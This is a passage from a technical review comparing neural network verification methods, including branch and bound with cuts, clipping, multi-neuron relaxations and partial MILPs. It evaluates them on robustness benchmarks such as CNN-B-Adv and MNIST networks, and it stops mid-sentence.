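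| GCP-CROWN | 2,581 | 4 s | 0% |

β-CROWN, the branch-and-bound method inside α,β-CROWN, went through about 1,760 branches per second. The older verifier with the LP solver managed fewer than one every two seconds. The two results come from different papers and machines, so the ratio of about 4,000 is only a rough guide, but it is large enough to make up for a looser bound in each case.

### What a longer time limit adds

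A simple model shows why speed alone eventually stops helping. Suppose the bound before any split misses the property's limit by D, and each split along a path improves it by s. Every path then needs D/s splits, and the search tree has

2^(D/s)

leaves. The time needed is roughly proportional to this number.

Raising the time limit from 30 to 2,000 seconds multiplies the number of cases the verifier can check by 67, which is enough for about six more levels of the tree. By contrast, doubling s reduces the number of leaves to its square root, so a tree with a million leaves shrinks to a thousand. A good branching rule splits the most useful ReLUs first, so later levels probably improve the bound less than the model assumes. The same increase in time had a small effect for α,β-CROWN on the MNIST network with 500 ReLUs, which fits the model.

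Choosing better splits, for example with the lookahead rule of Davis and colleagues, can raise s. Avoiding one unhelpful split near the top of the tree can halve the number of nodes below it.

### Taking cuts from a MILP solver that never finishes

A cut improves the bound without a split. Zhang and colleagues became interested in cuts after running Gurobi on the full MILP with activation bounds from α-CROWN. On oval21, a set of 30 difficult CIFAR-10 queries, this simple combination proved 15 properties, while the best tools in the 2021 competition proved 11. It also explored far fewer branches, because the solver's cuts often produced most of the improvement in the bound before branching began.

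GCP-CROWN uses the MILP solver only to generate cuts. It starts one solver on the CPU for each output bound, with branching disabled. Meanwhile, α,β-CROWN runs branch and bound on the GPU and collects any new cuts after each round. The solver derives the cuts for the whole problem, before any split, so they are valid in every branch. If it finds none, the search continues as β-CROWN. GCP-CROWN also tries the easiest branches first, reversing the usual order, which gives the solver time to find stronger cuts for the harder ones.

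The GPU handles each cut through a multiplier, in the same way as a split. Write yₐ and y_b for the outputs of the two ReLUs in the original example, and take the cut y_b ≤ 1 − x₂ from the discussion of tighter encodings. For any β ≥ 0,

z ≤ 2yₐ + y_b + β·(1 − x₂ − y_b).

With β = 1, the two y_b terms cancel. Replacing yₐ with the linear upper bound from its triangle relaxation then gives z ≤ 3 + x₁ ≤ 4, without an LP solver.

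Earlier bound propagation methods could not use most of a MILP solver's cuts because they eliminated the binary variables δ. GCP-CROWN keeps δ in the relaxation, with values from 0 to 1. This was necessary on oval21, where the solver generated 65,647 cuts for the 39 output bounds that needed a search, and every cut contained at least one δ.

The cuts improved the starting bounds only moderately. The average lower bound on the margin was −2.54 before any cuts or branching, and the cuts raised it by 0.51. This was enough to prove 4 of the 39 bounds without a split. But in the model above, closing a fifth of the distance also removes a fifth of the levels. A tree that needed 20 levels would need 16, with one sixteenth of the leaves. GCP-CROWN proved 23 of the 30 oval21 properties, and attacks show that at most 27 hold. (The text of the paper gives 22, but the time-out rate fits 23.)

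This advantage depends on the MILP solver producing cuts in time. Zhou and colleagues found that on networks for the image datasets CIFAR-100 (100 classes) and TinyImageNet (200 classes), the solver could not finish even the first linear program within 200 seconds. Without cuts, GCP-CROWN proved 119 CIFAR-100 properties, the same number as β-CROWN, and 134 TinyImageNet properties, one fewer than β-CROWN.

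### Cuts from branches already closed

BICCOS, which Zhou and colleagues developed in response, needs no MILP solver because it derives its cuts from the branch-and-bound search. When a verifier proves the property in one branch, it normally discards that branch without using the result in the others. BICCOS keeps the result as a cut that excludes the combination of ReLU states it has ruled out.

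Take the property z ≤ 4.5 in the original example, and suppose the verifier splits on a and then on b. When both ReLUs are active, z is at most 4, so it closes that branch. Any violating input must therefore make at least one ReLU inactive:

δₐ + δ_b ≤ 1.

In a new search, this cut would prove the property before any split. Since yₐ ≤ 2δₐ and y_b ≤ 2δ_b,

z ≤ 4δₐ + 2δ_b ≤ 2 + 2δₐ ≤ 4.

In general, if the closed branch makes the ReLUs in a set P active and those in a set N inactive, the cut is

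Σ δ over P − Σ δ over N ≤ |P| − 1.

Such a cut also removes real inputs. For example, at x₁ = 1 and x₂ = 0, both ReLUs are active and z = 3. Removing this input is safe when verifying z ≤ 4.5 because the input satisfies that property. But the verifier can't treat a bound that relies on the cut as a general upper bound on z, or reuse the cut for a stricter property.

The cut has no effect in the tree that produced it, because every other branch already makes a or b inactive. BICCOS therefore tries to shorten the cut. It scores each ReLU in the closed branch by how much the bound improved when the verifier split on it, drops some of the lowest-scoring ones, and checks whether the remaining states still prove the property. It keeps any ReLU whose split has a positive multiplier.

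In the example, splitting on a left the bound at 5, while splitting on b lowered it to 4. BICCOS would drop a and test the case "b active" alone. The bound is still 4, so the cut becomes

δ_b ≤ 0.

This shorter cut applies in every branch. With b inactive, z ≤ a + 2 ≤ 4, and the search ends. The shortened cut corrects the verifier's poor first split.

Branches close to the root produce the shortest cuts, so BICCOS searches the tree level by level. It can also grow several shallow trees before the main search and share the cuts among them. In Zhou and colleagues' comparison over ten sets of queries, adding these trees raised the share of queries verified on two sets, lowered it on four and made no difference on four. These results don't support their claim that the trees improve performance significantly.

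The main effect comes from the cuts themselves. The table gives the verified shares for three sets.

| Method | CNN-B-Adv | oval22 | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| β-CROWN | 47.5% | 66.7% | 59.5% |
| GCP-CROWN | 49.0% | 83.3% | 59.5% |
| BICCOS cuts only | 52.0% | 73.3% | 62.5% |
| BICCOS, automatic settings | 54.5% | 86.7% | 62.5% |
| Upper limit from attacks | 65.0% | 90.0% | 84.0% |

On the small oval22 networks, the MILP solver's cuts helped more than the BICCOS cuts. The automatic settings, which can combine both kinds, did best there. On the much larger CIFAR-100 networks, only the BICCOS cuts were available.

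Shortening the cuts takes 3 to 20 seconds in total on a hard query, and the additional trees take another 2 to 10. With a 30-second limit, most of the time could therefore go into preparing cuts that the search has no time left to use.

### Tighter hidden bounds during the search

Cuts and multipliers improve the bound on the output, but the hidden neurons keep the activation bounds they had before the first split because propagating new bounds through the network for every branch takes too long. Zhou and colleagues estimate that it can take 10 seconds per branch on a network with hidden layers of 4,096, 2,048 and 100 neurons.

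Clip-and-Verify reuses linear bounds that the verifier has already computed. Bound propagation gives every neuron a lower and an upper bound that are linear functions of the network's inputs. If a branch makes a ReLU active, its upper bound must be at least 0, which gives a linear constraint on the inputs. A verifier that splits the input region instead of the ReLUs can get a similar constraint from the output's upper bound, since a violation is possible only where that bound exceeds the limit.

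In the two-neuron example, the output bound is z ≤ 3 + 1.5x₁ + 0.5x₂. A violation of z ≤ 4.5 therefore requires

1.5x₁ + 0.5x₂ ≥ 1.5.

"Relaxed clipping" replaces the input region with the smallest box that contains every input satisfying this constraint. Since x₂ is at most 1, x₁ must be at least (1.5 − 0.5)/1.5 = ⅔. Since x₁ is at most 1, x₂ must be at least 0. On the smaller box, a lies between ⅔ and 2 and b between −⅓ and 1. The first ReLU is now active, and the output bound falls to 4.25, which proves the property. Linear programming gave the same result earlier, but clipping needs only a few additions and divisions.

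"Complete clipping" keeps the constraint itself and uses it to bound individual neurons. For the lower bound on a, it adds the constraint with a multiplier β and minimises over the original square:

1.5β − |1 − 1.5β| − |1 − 0.5β|.

This is a valid lower bound on a for every β ≥ 0. Its largest value is 1, at β = 2, compared with ⅔ from relaxed clipping. The expression consists of straight pieces that meet where one of the absolute values is 0, so the verifier only has to check those points. With several constraints, it adjusts one multiplier at a time. Zhou and colleagues measured 0.0028 seconds per round for this procedure on a GPU and 2.47 seconds for Gurobi, even though they limited Gurobi to ten steps per problem.

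Applying complete clipping to every neuron in a large network would still take too long, so Clip-and-Verify ranks the neurons by BaBSR score and applies it only to the highest-ranked ones. The others benefit only from the smaller box. Like a partial MILP, Clip-and-Verify selects some of the neurons, but it tightens their bounds instead of giving them binary variables.

The next table shows how much clipping saved when the verifier split the input region. The benchmarks are ACAS Xu, a set of neural controllers (lsnc) and a set of networks used in computer systems (nn4sys). Each cell gives the number of subproblems and the total time on verified queries. The relaxed version clips after each split, which is slightly faster than clipping before the split.

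| Benchmark | No clipping | Relaxed clipping | Complete clipping |
|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu | 7.2 million (281 s) | 2.6 million (150 s) | 1.5 million (169 s) |
| lsnc | 142.3 million (115 s) | 66.4 million (98 s) | 5.3 million (84 s) |
| nn4sys | 4.4 million (1,581 s) | 2.3 million (1,166 s) | 2.1 million (2,846 s) |

The paper's headline 96% reduction in subproblems comes from lsnc, where the time fell by only 27%. On nn4sys, complete clipping halved the number of subproblems but took 80% longer than no clipping. Counting subproblems is therefore a poor way to compare methods that do different amounts of work on each one. The number of verified queries rose by one on ACAS Xu and did not change on the other two benchmarks.

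Clipping made a greater difference on harder control problems, which had a time limit of three days. For one model of a quadrotor drone, the search timed out without clipping, took 58 hours with relaxed clipping and took 22 hours with complete clipping. For a version with a larger region, the search finished only with complete clipping, after 29 hours.

The same paper also has the most useful comparison of cuts and clipping under equal time limits, because Zhou and colleagues ran all the methods on the same hardware. They allowed 200 seconds per query on CNN-B-Adv and 100 on the CIFAR-100 and TinyImageNet networks. The table gives the number of properties verified out of 200 queries each.

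| Method | CNN-B-Adv | CIFAR-100 | TinyImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| β-CROWN | 94 | 119 | 135 |
| GCP-CROWN | 99 | – | – |
| BICCOS | 102 | 121 | 138 |
| Clipping with β-CROWN | 98 | 126 | 140 |
| Clipping with BICCOS | 103 | 131 | 144 |
| Upper limit from attacks | 130 | 168 | 157 |

On the two larger sets, clipping helped more than the BICCOS cuts, and combining them helped more than either alone. On CNN-B-Adv, β-CROWN's result was 36 images below the upper limit, and the combination decided only 9 of those images.

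Results for the same method differ between papers by as much as many of these gains. The BICCOS paper reports verifying 109 images (54.5%) on CNN-B-Adv, whereas the later run verified 102. Different hardware or settings may explain the gap, but a gain of a few images is convincing only when the same group ran both methods under the same conditions.

### Why single-neuron relaxations have a limit

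Without splits or cuts, optimizing multipliers and slopes can at best reach the optimum of the LP relaxation. Salman and colleagues called this limit the "convex relaxation barrier" in a 2019 paper. According to Zhang and colleagues, that paper showed that many bound propagation methods are no stronger than one based on the triangle relaxation.

In the example, the bound on z is 5 because the two triangles allow yₐ = 2 and y_b = 1 at the same input. No input to the network produces that pair. The two outputs together satisfy

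yₐ + y_b ≤ 2,

which no constraint on a single ReLU can express. With this inequality, z = yₐ + (yₐ + y_b) ≤ 2 + 2 = 4, and the property follows without a binary variable.

PRIMA computes multi-neuron constraints by approximating the convex hull of the joint inputs and outputs of groups of neurons, then passes the constraints to an LP solver. MN-BaB uses multi-neuron constraints inside branch and bound. Like GCP-CROWN, it gives each constraint a multiplier so that it can bound the cases on a GPU. Each MN-BaB constraint involves a few neurons in the same layer and no δ variables.

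Tighter constraints haven't always led to more proofs. On four CIFAR-10 networks, MN-BaB verified 0.5 to 7.5 percentage points fewer images than β-CROWN, although its time limit was 600 seconds per image and β-CROWN's was 200. The results come from separate runs by the developers of competing methods, but the longer limit should have favoured MN-BaB. In the 2022 competition, MN-BaB verified 19 properties on a new sample of oval21, second to α,β-CROWN, which verified 25.

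Zhang and colleagues suggest that limiting each constraint to a single layer is too restrictive, because 99.5% of the cuts their MILP solver generated involved several layers. This is only indirect evidence, since the figure counts cuts whether or not they tightened the bound.

The number of possible groups is a more basic difficulty. A layer with 100 unstable ReLUs has 4,950 pairs and 161,700 groups of three, and each group can produce several constraints. A verifier that includes all these constraints may run out of time before the search starts.

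### Multi-neuron constraints for a selected few

*Neural Network Verification using Partial Multi-Neuron Relaxation* (Shmuel and Katz, 2026) avoids this by generating joint constraints for only two or three neurons at a time. Shmuel and Katz added the method, PMNR, to Marabou. PMNR replaces only the tightening step before the search, because repeating it in every branch would take too long.

PMNR starts with bounds from DeepPoly. It then uses a formula adapted from a branching rule to estimate how strongly splitting each unstable neuron would affect the range of the output. PMNR picks the layer with the highest total score and then the highest-scoring neurons in it. It considers the cases that splitting these neurons would create and derives constraints that hold in all of them, instead of branching, which would at least double the number of cases to solve.

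For the two ReLUs in the example, one candidate constraint is yₐ + y_b ≤ t, with t still to be determined. PMNR bounds the left-hand side for each combination of states:

| a | b | yₐ + y_b | Largest value |
|---|---|---|---|
| active | active | 2x₁ | 2 |
| active | inactive | x₁ + x₂ | 2 |
| inactive | active | x₁ − x₂ | 2 |
| inactive | inactive | 0 | 0 |

The largest of the four values gives t = 2, which yields the constraint that broke the barrier above. Other candidates use different signs or subtract a multiple of each neuron's input. Two neurons allow 4 combinations of signs, three allow 20 and four allow 72, which is why Shmuel and Katz stop at three. PMNR then solves linear programs with the new constraints to tighten the activation bounds. It repeats the whole process until the bounds stop improving or it reaches a set number of rounds (ten in these experiments).

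They compared PMNR with base Marabou, which uses DeepPoly alone, and with PMNR-ALL, a version that generates constraints for groups of neighbouring neurons in every layer. The queries were about the robustness of fully connected MNIST networks, and each had a limit of 14,100 seconds. Some of the networks use leaky ReLUs, which multiply negative inputs by a small number instead of returning 0. The table shows the number of queries solved.

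| Activations | Queries | Base Marabou | PMNR | PMNR-ALL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leaky ReLU, 5 × 100 | 100 | 97 | 100 | 40 |
| Leaky ReLU, 8 × 100 | 100 | 33 | 98 | 0 |
| Leaky ReLU, 14 × 28 | 36 | 26 | 29 | 0 |
| ReLU, sign and max | 36 | 18 | 18 | 0 |
| ReLU, bilinear and softmax | 36 | 10 | 29 | 36 |
| Leaky ReLU and sigmoid | 36 | 18 | 27 | 18 |
| Total | 344 | 202 | 301 | 94 |

PMNR solved 49% more queries than base Marabou, but 65 of the 99 additional queries came from a single network, the one with eight layers of leaky ReLUs. On the network with sign and max activations, it solved no more than the baseline. (The text of the paper says that base Marabou solved 156 of the first 272 queries, but the rows add up to 174, which also fits the 40% improvement the paper states for them.)

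Shmuel and Katz report that the mean time for solved queries fell by 17%, from 751 to 619 seconds. If every unsolved query counts as the full 14,100 seconds, the mean falls from about 6,260 to 2,300 seconds, a reduction of 63%. On most of the networks, dozens of easy queries still ran faster in base Marabou because DeepPoly's bounds were already good enough.

PMNR-ALL behaves like the full MILP under a time limit. Its constraints should usually be tighter than PMNR's, and on the network with bilinear and softmax activations it solved all 36 queries, seven more than PMNR, taking 6,485 seconds on average. But it solved none of the 172 queries on three other networks. Shmuel and Katz built PMNR-ALL themselves as a comparison, so its time-outs are weak evidence of how PRIMA or MN-BaB would have done.

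The results support choosing a few neurons over constraining nearly all of them. They don't show that PMNR would beat fast branch and bound on the ReLU networks in the earlier tables, because none of the six networks used only ordinary ReLUs and the baseline was Marabou on a two-core machine, not α,β-CROWN on a GPU.

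## When selective exactness beats full solving, and when it does not

On some networks, giving branch and bound more time settles almost no further queries. Liao and colleagues designed Hybrid MILP for these cases. It first runs α,β-CROWN for 10 seconds per image on small networks and 30 seconds on larger ones, to prove the easy images robust and find adversarial examples. For each undecided image, it then computes bounds layer by layer with partial MILPs, using SAS to choose which ReLUs to open.

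They tested it on seven networks, using the first 100 images of MNIST or CIFAR-10. The table shows how many images each verifier left undecided, with the mean time per image in brackets. The second column gives the number of images that could be robust, because the network classifies them correctly and no attack on them succeeded.

| Network | Possibly robust | α,β-CROWN, 30 s | α,β-CROWN, 2,000 s | Refined β-CROWN | Hybrid MILP |
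|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST 5 × 100 | 90 | 55 (19 s) | 50 (1,026 s) | 13 (92 s) | 13 (46 s) |
| MNIST 5 × 200 | 96 | 47 (17 s) | 46 (930 s) | 9 (80 s) | 8 (71 s) |
| MNIST 8 × 100 | 86 | 58 (20 s) | 58 (1,163 s) | 21 (102 s) | 15 (61 s) |
| MNIST 8 × 200 | 91 | 55 (18 s) | 54 (1,083 s) | 16 (83 s) | 8 (78 s) |
| MNIST 6 × 500 | 94 | 51 (16 s) | 50 (1,002 s) | – | 10 (402 s) |
| CNN-B-Adv | 62 | 22 (9 s) | 20 (373 s) | – | 11 (417 s) |
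| CIFAR-10 ResNet | 25 | 0 (2 s) | 0 (2 s) | – | 0 (2 s) |

On the first six networks, Hybrid MILP left 9 to 46 fewer images undecided than α,β-CROWN did with 2,000 seconds. (The paper's text gives 9 to 43, but the 8 × 200 row gives 46.) On the ResNet, α,β-CROWN settled everything in two seconds, and the partial MILP never ran.

### Networks trained without regard to verification

The first six networks are "verification-agnostic", meaning that nobody trained them to be easy to verify. The evidence against solving the full program is strong on these networks. On the 5 × 100 network, with a limit of 10,000 seconds per image, Hybrid MILP proved 77 images robust, compared with 40 for the full MILP. Two other complete verifiers, NNenum and Marabou, proved 49 and 28. The full MILP averaged 6,100 seconds per image, about 130 times as long as Hybrid MILP. Better activation bounds might have improved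 the full MILP's result, but they would have to close a large gap.

Other branch-and-bound verifiers had the same difficulty as α,β-CROWN. With 2,000 seconds, MN-BaB left 50 images undecided on 5 × 100, 55 on 6 × 500 and 24 on CNN-B-Adv.

The difference between the methods is clearer in the time each needs per additional image than in the averages. On 5 × 100, α,β-CROWN leaves 57 images undecided after 10 seconds. Raising its limit to 2,000 seconds settles seven more, at about four hours per additional image. Hybrid MILP's second stage settles 44 more, at about 90 seconds each. On CNN-B-Adv, starting from the 30-second results, a longer branch-and-bound run takes about five hours per additional image, and the partial MILP takes about one hour.

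The second stage is therefore much slower on the larger networks. Dividing its total time by the number of images that reach it gives about 70 seconds per image on 5 × 100, 130 on 8 × 200, 760 on 6 × 500 and 1,860 on CNN-B-Adv. With these settings, a user with three minutes per query could run Hybrid MILP on the four smaller MNIST networks but not on 6 × 500 or CNN-B-Adv.

Liao and colleagues also looked for the largest perturbation they could verify for one image on the 6 × 500 network, for which an adversarial example exists at about 0.11 per pixel. α,β-CROWN proved robustness up to 0.0467 within 10,000 seconds, while the partial MILP reached about 0.105. (The paper prints 1.054, which exceeds a pixel's whole range, so the decimal point is probably misplaced.) This is only one image, but the result fits the table. As the region grows, the triangles in the hidden layers widen, and a search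 that doesn't tighten them needs more splits.

### Shallow networks, where full MILPs keep up

Refined β-CROWN is the most informative baseline in the table because it also runs MILPs on hidden neurons, but full MILPs rather than partial ones. On the two networks with five hidden layers, it can do this for nearly every neuron. It leaves the same number of images undecided as Hybrid MILP on 5 × 100 and one more on 5 × 200. Hybrid MILP is twice as fast on 5 × 100 and 11% faster on 5 × 200.

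With eight hidden layers, the full MILPs become too slow for many neurons, and Refined β-CROWN leaves more images undecided than Hybrid MILP does, by six on 8 × 100 and eight on 8 × 200. The evidence for a real difference is strongest if Hybrid MILP settled every image that Refined β-CROWN settled. In that case, a split as uneven as 6 to 0 would occur by chance about 3% of the time, and 8 to 0 about 0.8%. So partial MILPs probably have an advantage on the deeper networks, though its size is uncertain.

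Full MILPs achieve most of Hybrid MILP's improvement over α,β-CROWN without selecting which ReLUs to open. On 8 × 200, α,β-CROWN leaves 54 images undecided. Refined β-CROWN, which tightens the hidden bounds with full MILPs, leaves 16, and Hybrid MILP, which uses partial MILPs, leaves 8. Refined β-CROWN therefore achieves 38 of the 46 images gained, or 83%. The share is 86% on 8 × 100, 97% on 5 × 200 and 100% on 5 × 100. Refined β-CROWN and Hybrid MILP differ in other ways too, so this isn't a controlled comparison, but it suggests that the main benefit comes from running MILPs on hidden neurons at all, and that selecting ReLUs matters once those MILPs become too large to finish.

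Refined β-CROWN didn't run on 6 × 500 or CNN-B-Adv in these tests, and Liao and colleagues put its limit at about 2,000 ReLUs. Elsewhere, they quote a conflicting result for CNN-B-Adv, with 27% of images verified in 361 seconds each. So no other method comes close to partial MILPs on 6 × 500 in the published results.

### Networks trained to be verifiable

Training can remove most of the need for partial MILPs, as it did for the ResNet. That network's accuracy is only 29%, so it is a weak argument for this kind of training, though results on MNIST are better.

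*Certified Robustness via Sparse Second-Order Cone Relaxations* (2026) reports on four MNIST networks whose training included a bound on the worst-case error. Second-order cone programming generalises linear programming by allowing some curved constraints. For each network, the table shows the percentage of 300 images that it classified correctly, the percentage that each verifier proved robust to changes of up to 0.2 per pixel, and the percentage that it still classified correctly under an attack with the same limit.

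| Training method | Correct | α,β-CROWN | Cone relaxation | Survived attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IBP | 99.00 | 81.67 | 83.33 | 86.00 |
| CROWN-IBP | 97.67 | 87.33 | 88.33 | 90.00 |
| DeepPoly | 98.00 | 86.67 | 88.00 | 90.33 |
| Dual-WK | 82.00 | 61.00 | 61.67 | 62.67 |

α,β-CROWN left at most 4.33 percentage points unresolved, so no exact method could prove more than 13 further images on any of these networks. The cone relaxation gained between two and five images. For such networks, the evidence favours fast branch and bound, with slower methods only for the few images left over.

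The IBP network and the 5 × 100 network both classify 99% of images correctly, but α,β-CROWN proves twice as many of the IBP network's images robust, under changes nearly eight times as large. The architectures and test images also differ, so training may not explain the whole difference. Still, someone who can retrain the network would probably gain more from retraining it than from switching to any other verifier.

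The training can also target the MILP itself. In *Relaxation-Informed Training of Neural Network Surrogate Models*, Calvin Tsay adds penalties to the usual training loss:

- the total width of the activation bounds, which sets the constants in the big-M encoding
- a measure of how many ReLUs are unstable
- the gap between the LP relaxation and the network's true output at the training points.

Interval arithmetic consists of weighted sums and maxima, so training can differentiate the bounds with respect to the weights and reduce them by gradient descent. The gradient of the LP penalty comes from the multipliers in the LP solution. The width penalty alone can fall without tightening the output, because rescaling a network's weights can narrow its bounds. The LP penalty targets the output directly, and Tsay shows that the two penalties together approximate the full derivative of the relaxation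 gap.

In Tsay's tests, the training penalties reduced MILP solution times by up to four orders of magnitude with competitive accuracy. The networks approximated a numerical function over a fixed box of inputs. The results are good evidence that training can make the full MILP practical for such networks, but they don't show how robust an image classifier would be after the same training.

### Later results on the same convolutional network

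Of the six hard networks, only CNN-B-Adv has comparable published results from later verifiers. Zhou and colleagues tested BICCOS on it with a limit of 200 seconds, and ran BICCOS again when they tested Clip-and-Verify. Their image sets differ from the one Liao and colleagues used, so the last column divides the share of images verified by the share that could be robust.

| Verifier | Time limit | Verified | Possibly robust | Ratio |
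|---|---|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN | 2,000 s | 42% | 62% | 68% |
| Hybrid MILP | varies | 51% | 62% | 82% |
| β-CROWN | 200 s | 47% | 65% | 72% |
| GCP-CROWN | 200 s | 49.5% | 65% | 76% |
| BICCOS, first test | 200 s | 54.5% | 65% | 84% |
| BICCOS, later test | 200 s | 51% | 65% | 78% |
| Clip-and-Verify with BICCOS | 200 s | 51.5% | 65% | 79% |

Hybrid MILP's ratio lies within the range of the BICCOS results. Only 62 images could be robust, which makes its standard error about 5 percentage points, so we can't rank the two methods from these numbers. The β-CROWN row also suggests that the second image set is easier, which would favour Hybrid MILP in a direct comparison.

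The difference in speed is much larger. Assuming every undecided image used the full 200 seconds, BICCOS averaged about 31 seconds per image in its first test, compared with 417 seconds for Hybrid MILP. Part of this difference comes from hardware, because BICCOS ran on an H100 GPU and the partial MILP ran on 20 processor threads. But under a limit of a few minutes, the evidence for CNN-B-Adv now favours branch and bound with cuts.

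The same is true of six related convolutional networks, where Clip-and-Verify with BICCOS came within 0.5 to 5 percentage points of the upper limit and took a mean of 1 to 8 seconds per verified image. On most of them, a partial MILP could prove little more.

Liao and colleagues overgeneralize when they conclude that partial MILP has no alternative on hard instances because other methods are more than ten times slower. In their own table, Refined β-CROWN takes at most twice as long on the shallow networks for nearly the same result. BICCOS, which predates their paper and isn't mentioned in it, is a counterexample on CNN-B-Adv. The claim is still plausible for 6 × 500, where nobody appears to have published a better result.

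Combining the two approaches might work better than using either alone. Hybrid MILP's first stage could run BICCOS or Clip-and-Verify instead of the older α,β-CROWN configuration, leaving fewer images for the slow second stage. Nobody has reported testing this, so it is unclear how many of the images that partial MILPs settle would also be settled by cuts.

### How strong the evidence is

All the results for Hybrid MILP come from its developers, and there appears to be no independent replication. They also ran most of the baselines, so at least those comparisons use the same images.

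The most important missing baseline is GCP-CROWN, which Liao and colleagues didn't run because it needs the commercial solver CPLEX, which they didn't have. They instead infer that Hybrid MILP is better than GCP-CROWN from published results on CNN-B-Adv, where GCP-CROWN verified 2 percentage points more images than β-CROWN, and Hybrid MILP verified 9 points more than α,β-CROWN given 2,000 seconds. This inference is reasonable for CNN-B-Adv but doesn't extend to the MNIST networks. GCP-CROWN takes its cuts from a MILP solver, which works best on small networks, and five of the six hard networks have at most 3,000 ReLUs. GCP-CROWN could do much better on these than α,β-CROWN did.

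There is also no comparison between Hybrid MILP and LayerABS, which timed out on 10 to 25 of 100 correctly classified images on fully connected MNIST networks of similar size. Those rates are close enough to Hybrid MILP's that either method could do better in a test on the same images. Branching rules have also improved, for example with the lookahead method of Davis and colleagues, so a current version of α,β-CROWN might leave fewer images undecided than the table shows.

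The developers set the number of opened ReLUs by hand, so they may have fitted it to the test images. This seems a minor concern for the MNIST networks, because all five use the same schedule even though they range from 500 to 3,000 ReLUs. CNN-B-Adv has its own schedule, and there is no second convolutional network to test it on.

Hybrid MILP was probably at a hardware disadvantage in these tests, since only α,β-CROWN made heavy use of a GPU. A faster GPU would shorten the branch-and-bound runs but would probably leave almost as many images undecided. The ranking by undecided images on the MNIST networks is therefore more reliable than the running-time ratios.

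The results also depend on which images are tested. In tests on 1,000 images by β-CROWN's developers, the refined version left 14.3% undecided on 5 × 100, 13.7% on 5 × 200, 20.0% on 8 × 100 and 17.6% on 8 × 200. The 13.7% for 5 × 200 is well above the 9% in the table, so the first 100 images may be easier than average for that network. Hybrid MILP's 8% could be too low for the same reason.

Finally, each architecture appears only once, so a result for one 8 × 100 network may not hold for another. *On the Extreme Variance of Certified Local Robustness Across Model Seeds* (2026) is about how much certified robustness varies between networks with the same architecture but different training seeds.

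### Queries that need a counterexample

If the property is false, tighter bounds can't settle the query, because the verifier has to find an input that violates the property. In the results above, α,β-CROWN finds every adversarial example, and the partial MILPs only add proofs. Some of the images that Hybrid MILP left undecided may have adversarial examples that it had little chance of finding.

An attack is the first choice for finding a counterexample, since it takes only seconds. When attacks fail, complete methods have an advantage because every solution of the full MILP corresponds to a computation of the network. The difficulty is making the MILP small enough to solve.

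One way to use exact solving selectively is to divide the input region until each part is easy. *FocusBranch* (Deng, He and colleagues, 2026) verifies robustness against an attacker who may change a few pixels by any amount. A 28 × 28 image has about 2.4 · 10¹² sets of five pixels, far too many to check one at a time. FocusBranch uses bound propagation to prove large groups of sets safe together and splits the groups it can't prove safe. It calls a MILP solver only when a subproblem specifies all five pixels and the bounds still don't prove it safe. The solver finds a violating image or proves that this set of pixels has none. With only five pixels free to change, far fewer ReLUs are likely to be unstable than in the original problem.

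With up to five changed pixels, FocusBranch verified 87.2% of the instances on fully connected networks, taking 75 seconds on average. The strongest earlier verifier verified 42.5%. The comparison doesn't isolate what the MILP calls contributed, but the design shows a sensible use for full solving as the last step, after other methods have made the problem small. An ordinary robustness query, where every pixel may change slightly, is harder to divide into small problems.

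### Properties over the whole input space

Global robustness requires that similar inputs produce similar outputs everywhere, not only near one test image. For a network output N, an input change of at most ε per coordinate and a permitted output change δ, the property is

|N(x) − N(x′)| ≤ δ for all x and x′ in the input space whose coordinates differ by at most ε.

A verifier has to analyze two copies of the network at once, so the full MILP has twice as many ReLUs. Most are unstable in both copies because x can be anywhere in the input space.

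For the two-neuron network, the ordinary LP relaxation gives a bound eight times too large when each input may change by at most 0.1. While a is active, z equals 3x₁ + x₂ or 2x₁ + 2x₂, so it can change by at most 0.4. Elsewhere it changes more slowly, so the exact answer is 0.4. In the LP relaxation of the two copies, the first copy may have z = 3.2 at x₁ = x₂ = 0.1 while the second has z = 0 at x₁ = x₂ = 0, so the relaxed bound is 3.2.

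Fukuda, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Branch and Bound for Relational Verification of Neural Networks*, use a relaxation that keeps track of the difference between the copies. Let d be the difference between the values entering the same ReLU in the two copies, with −D ≤ d ≤ D. The difference between the ReLU's outputs then lies between (d − D)/2 and (d + D)/2. In the example, D = 0.2 for both ReLUs. Writing dₐ and d_b for the differences in a and b, the change in z is at most

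2·(dₐ + 0.2)/2 + (d_b + 0.2)/2 = 0.3 + dₐ + d_b/2 ≤ 0.5.

This bound is much closer to 0.4, and the verifier has not split anything yet.

Their verifier, SABRE, splits on the sign of such a difference instead of on the state of one ReLU. If d_b ≥ 0, the output difference of b's ReLU is at most d_b, and the change in z is at most 0.2 + dₐ + d_b ≤ 0.4. If d_b ≤ 0, the output difference is at most 0, and the bound is 0.2 + dₐ ≤ 0.4. One split therefore gives the exact answer here.

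SABRE remains incomplete on larger networks. If d is positive, the output difference is only known to lie between 0 and d, so some error can remain even after every split. Fukuda and colleagues still report that on 817 problems it solved more instances, in less time, than methods that split individual ReLUs. These are again the developers' own tests, but they suggest that bounding differences directly works better than treating the two copies as one large ordinary network.

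Liao and colleagues name global properties as a direction for future work but haven't tested Hybrid MILP on them. The small example gives some reason for optimism, since two of the four possible binary variables, both in the first copy, are enough for the exact answer. The second copy needs none because the maximisation already gives it its correct, smallest output. The main doubt is whether the method scales. On the 6 × 500 network, raising the perturbation from 0.035 to 0.1 made each partial MILP about 30 times slower, and a global property covers the entire pixel range. A partial MILP would probably also need the difference constraints, and perhaps a network trained for tight relaxations over the whole input space.

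### Choosing a method for a given network and time limit

The order in which a verifier tries its methods affects the total time. Suppose a fast method takes t seconds per query on average and settles a share p of the queries, while the next method takes T seconds on each query it receives. Running the fast method first saves time if

t < p·T.

*Cascading Robustness Verification* (2026) shows what happens when this condition fails. It runs a sequence of increasingly slow verifiers on MNIST. With changes of up to 0.15 per pixel, the fastest verifier took 25.57 minutes per image and proved no images robust. The next took 144.11 minutes and proved 84% robust, and the slowest proved the same 84% in 318.27 minutes. The better of two cascades took 169.68 minutes, which the paper counts as a 47% reduction from the slowest verifier's time. But that is the sum of the two faster verifiers' times, so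 starting with the middle one would have been quicker.

The same condition helps decide how long to run branch and bound before switching to partial MILPs. On CNN-B-Adv, raising the limit from 10 to 30 seconds adds 4.4 seconds per image and settles 6% more images, each of which would otherwise take about 1,860 seconds. That saves about 110 seconds per image on average. On 5 × 100, the same change adds 12 seconds per image and saves about 1.4. Hybrid MILP uses a limit of 10 seconds on the four smaller networks and 30 on the two larger ones, which agrees with the condition for all six.

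For a particular network and time limit, the evidence suggests the following procedure.

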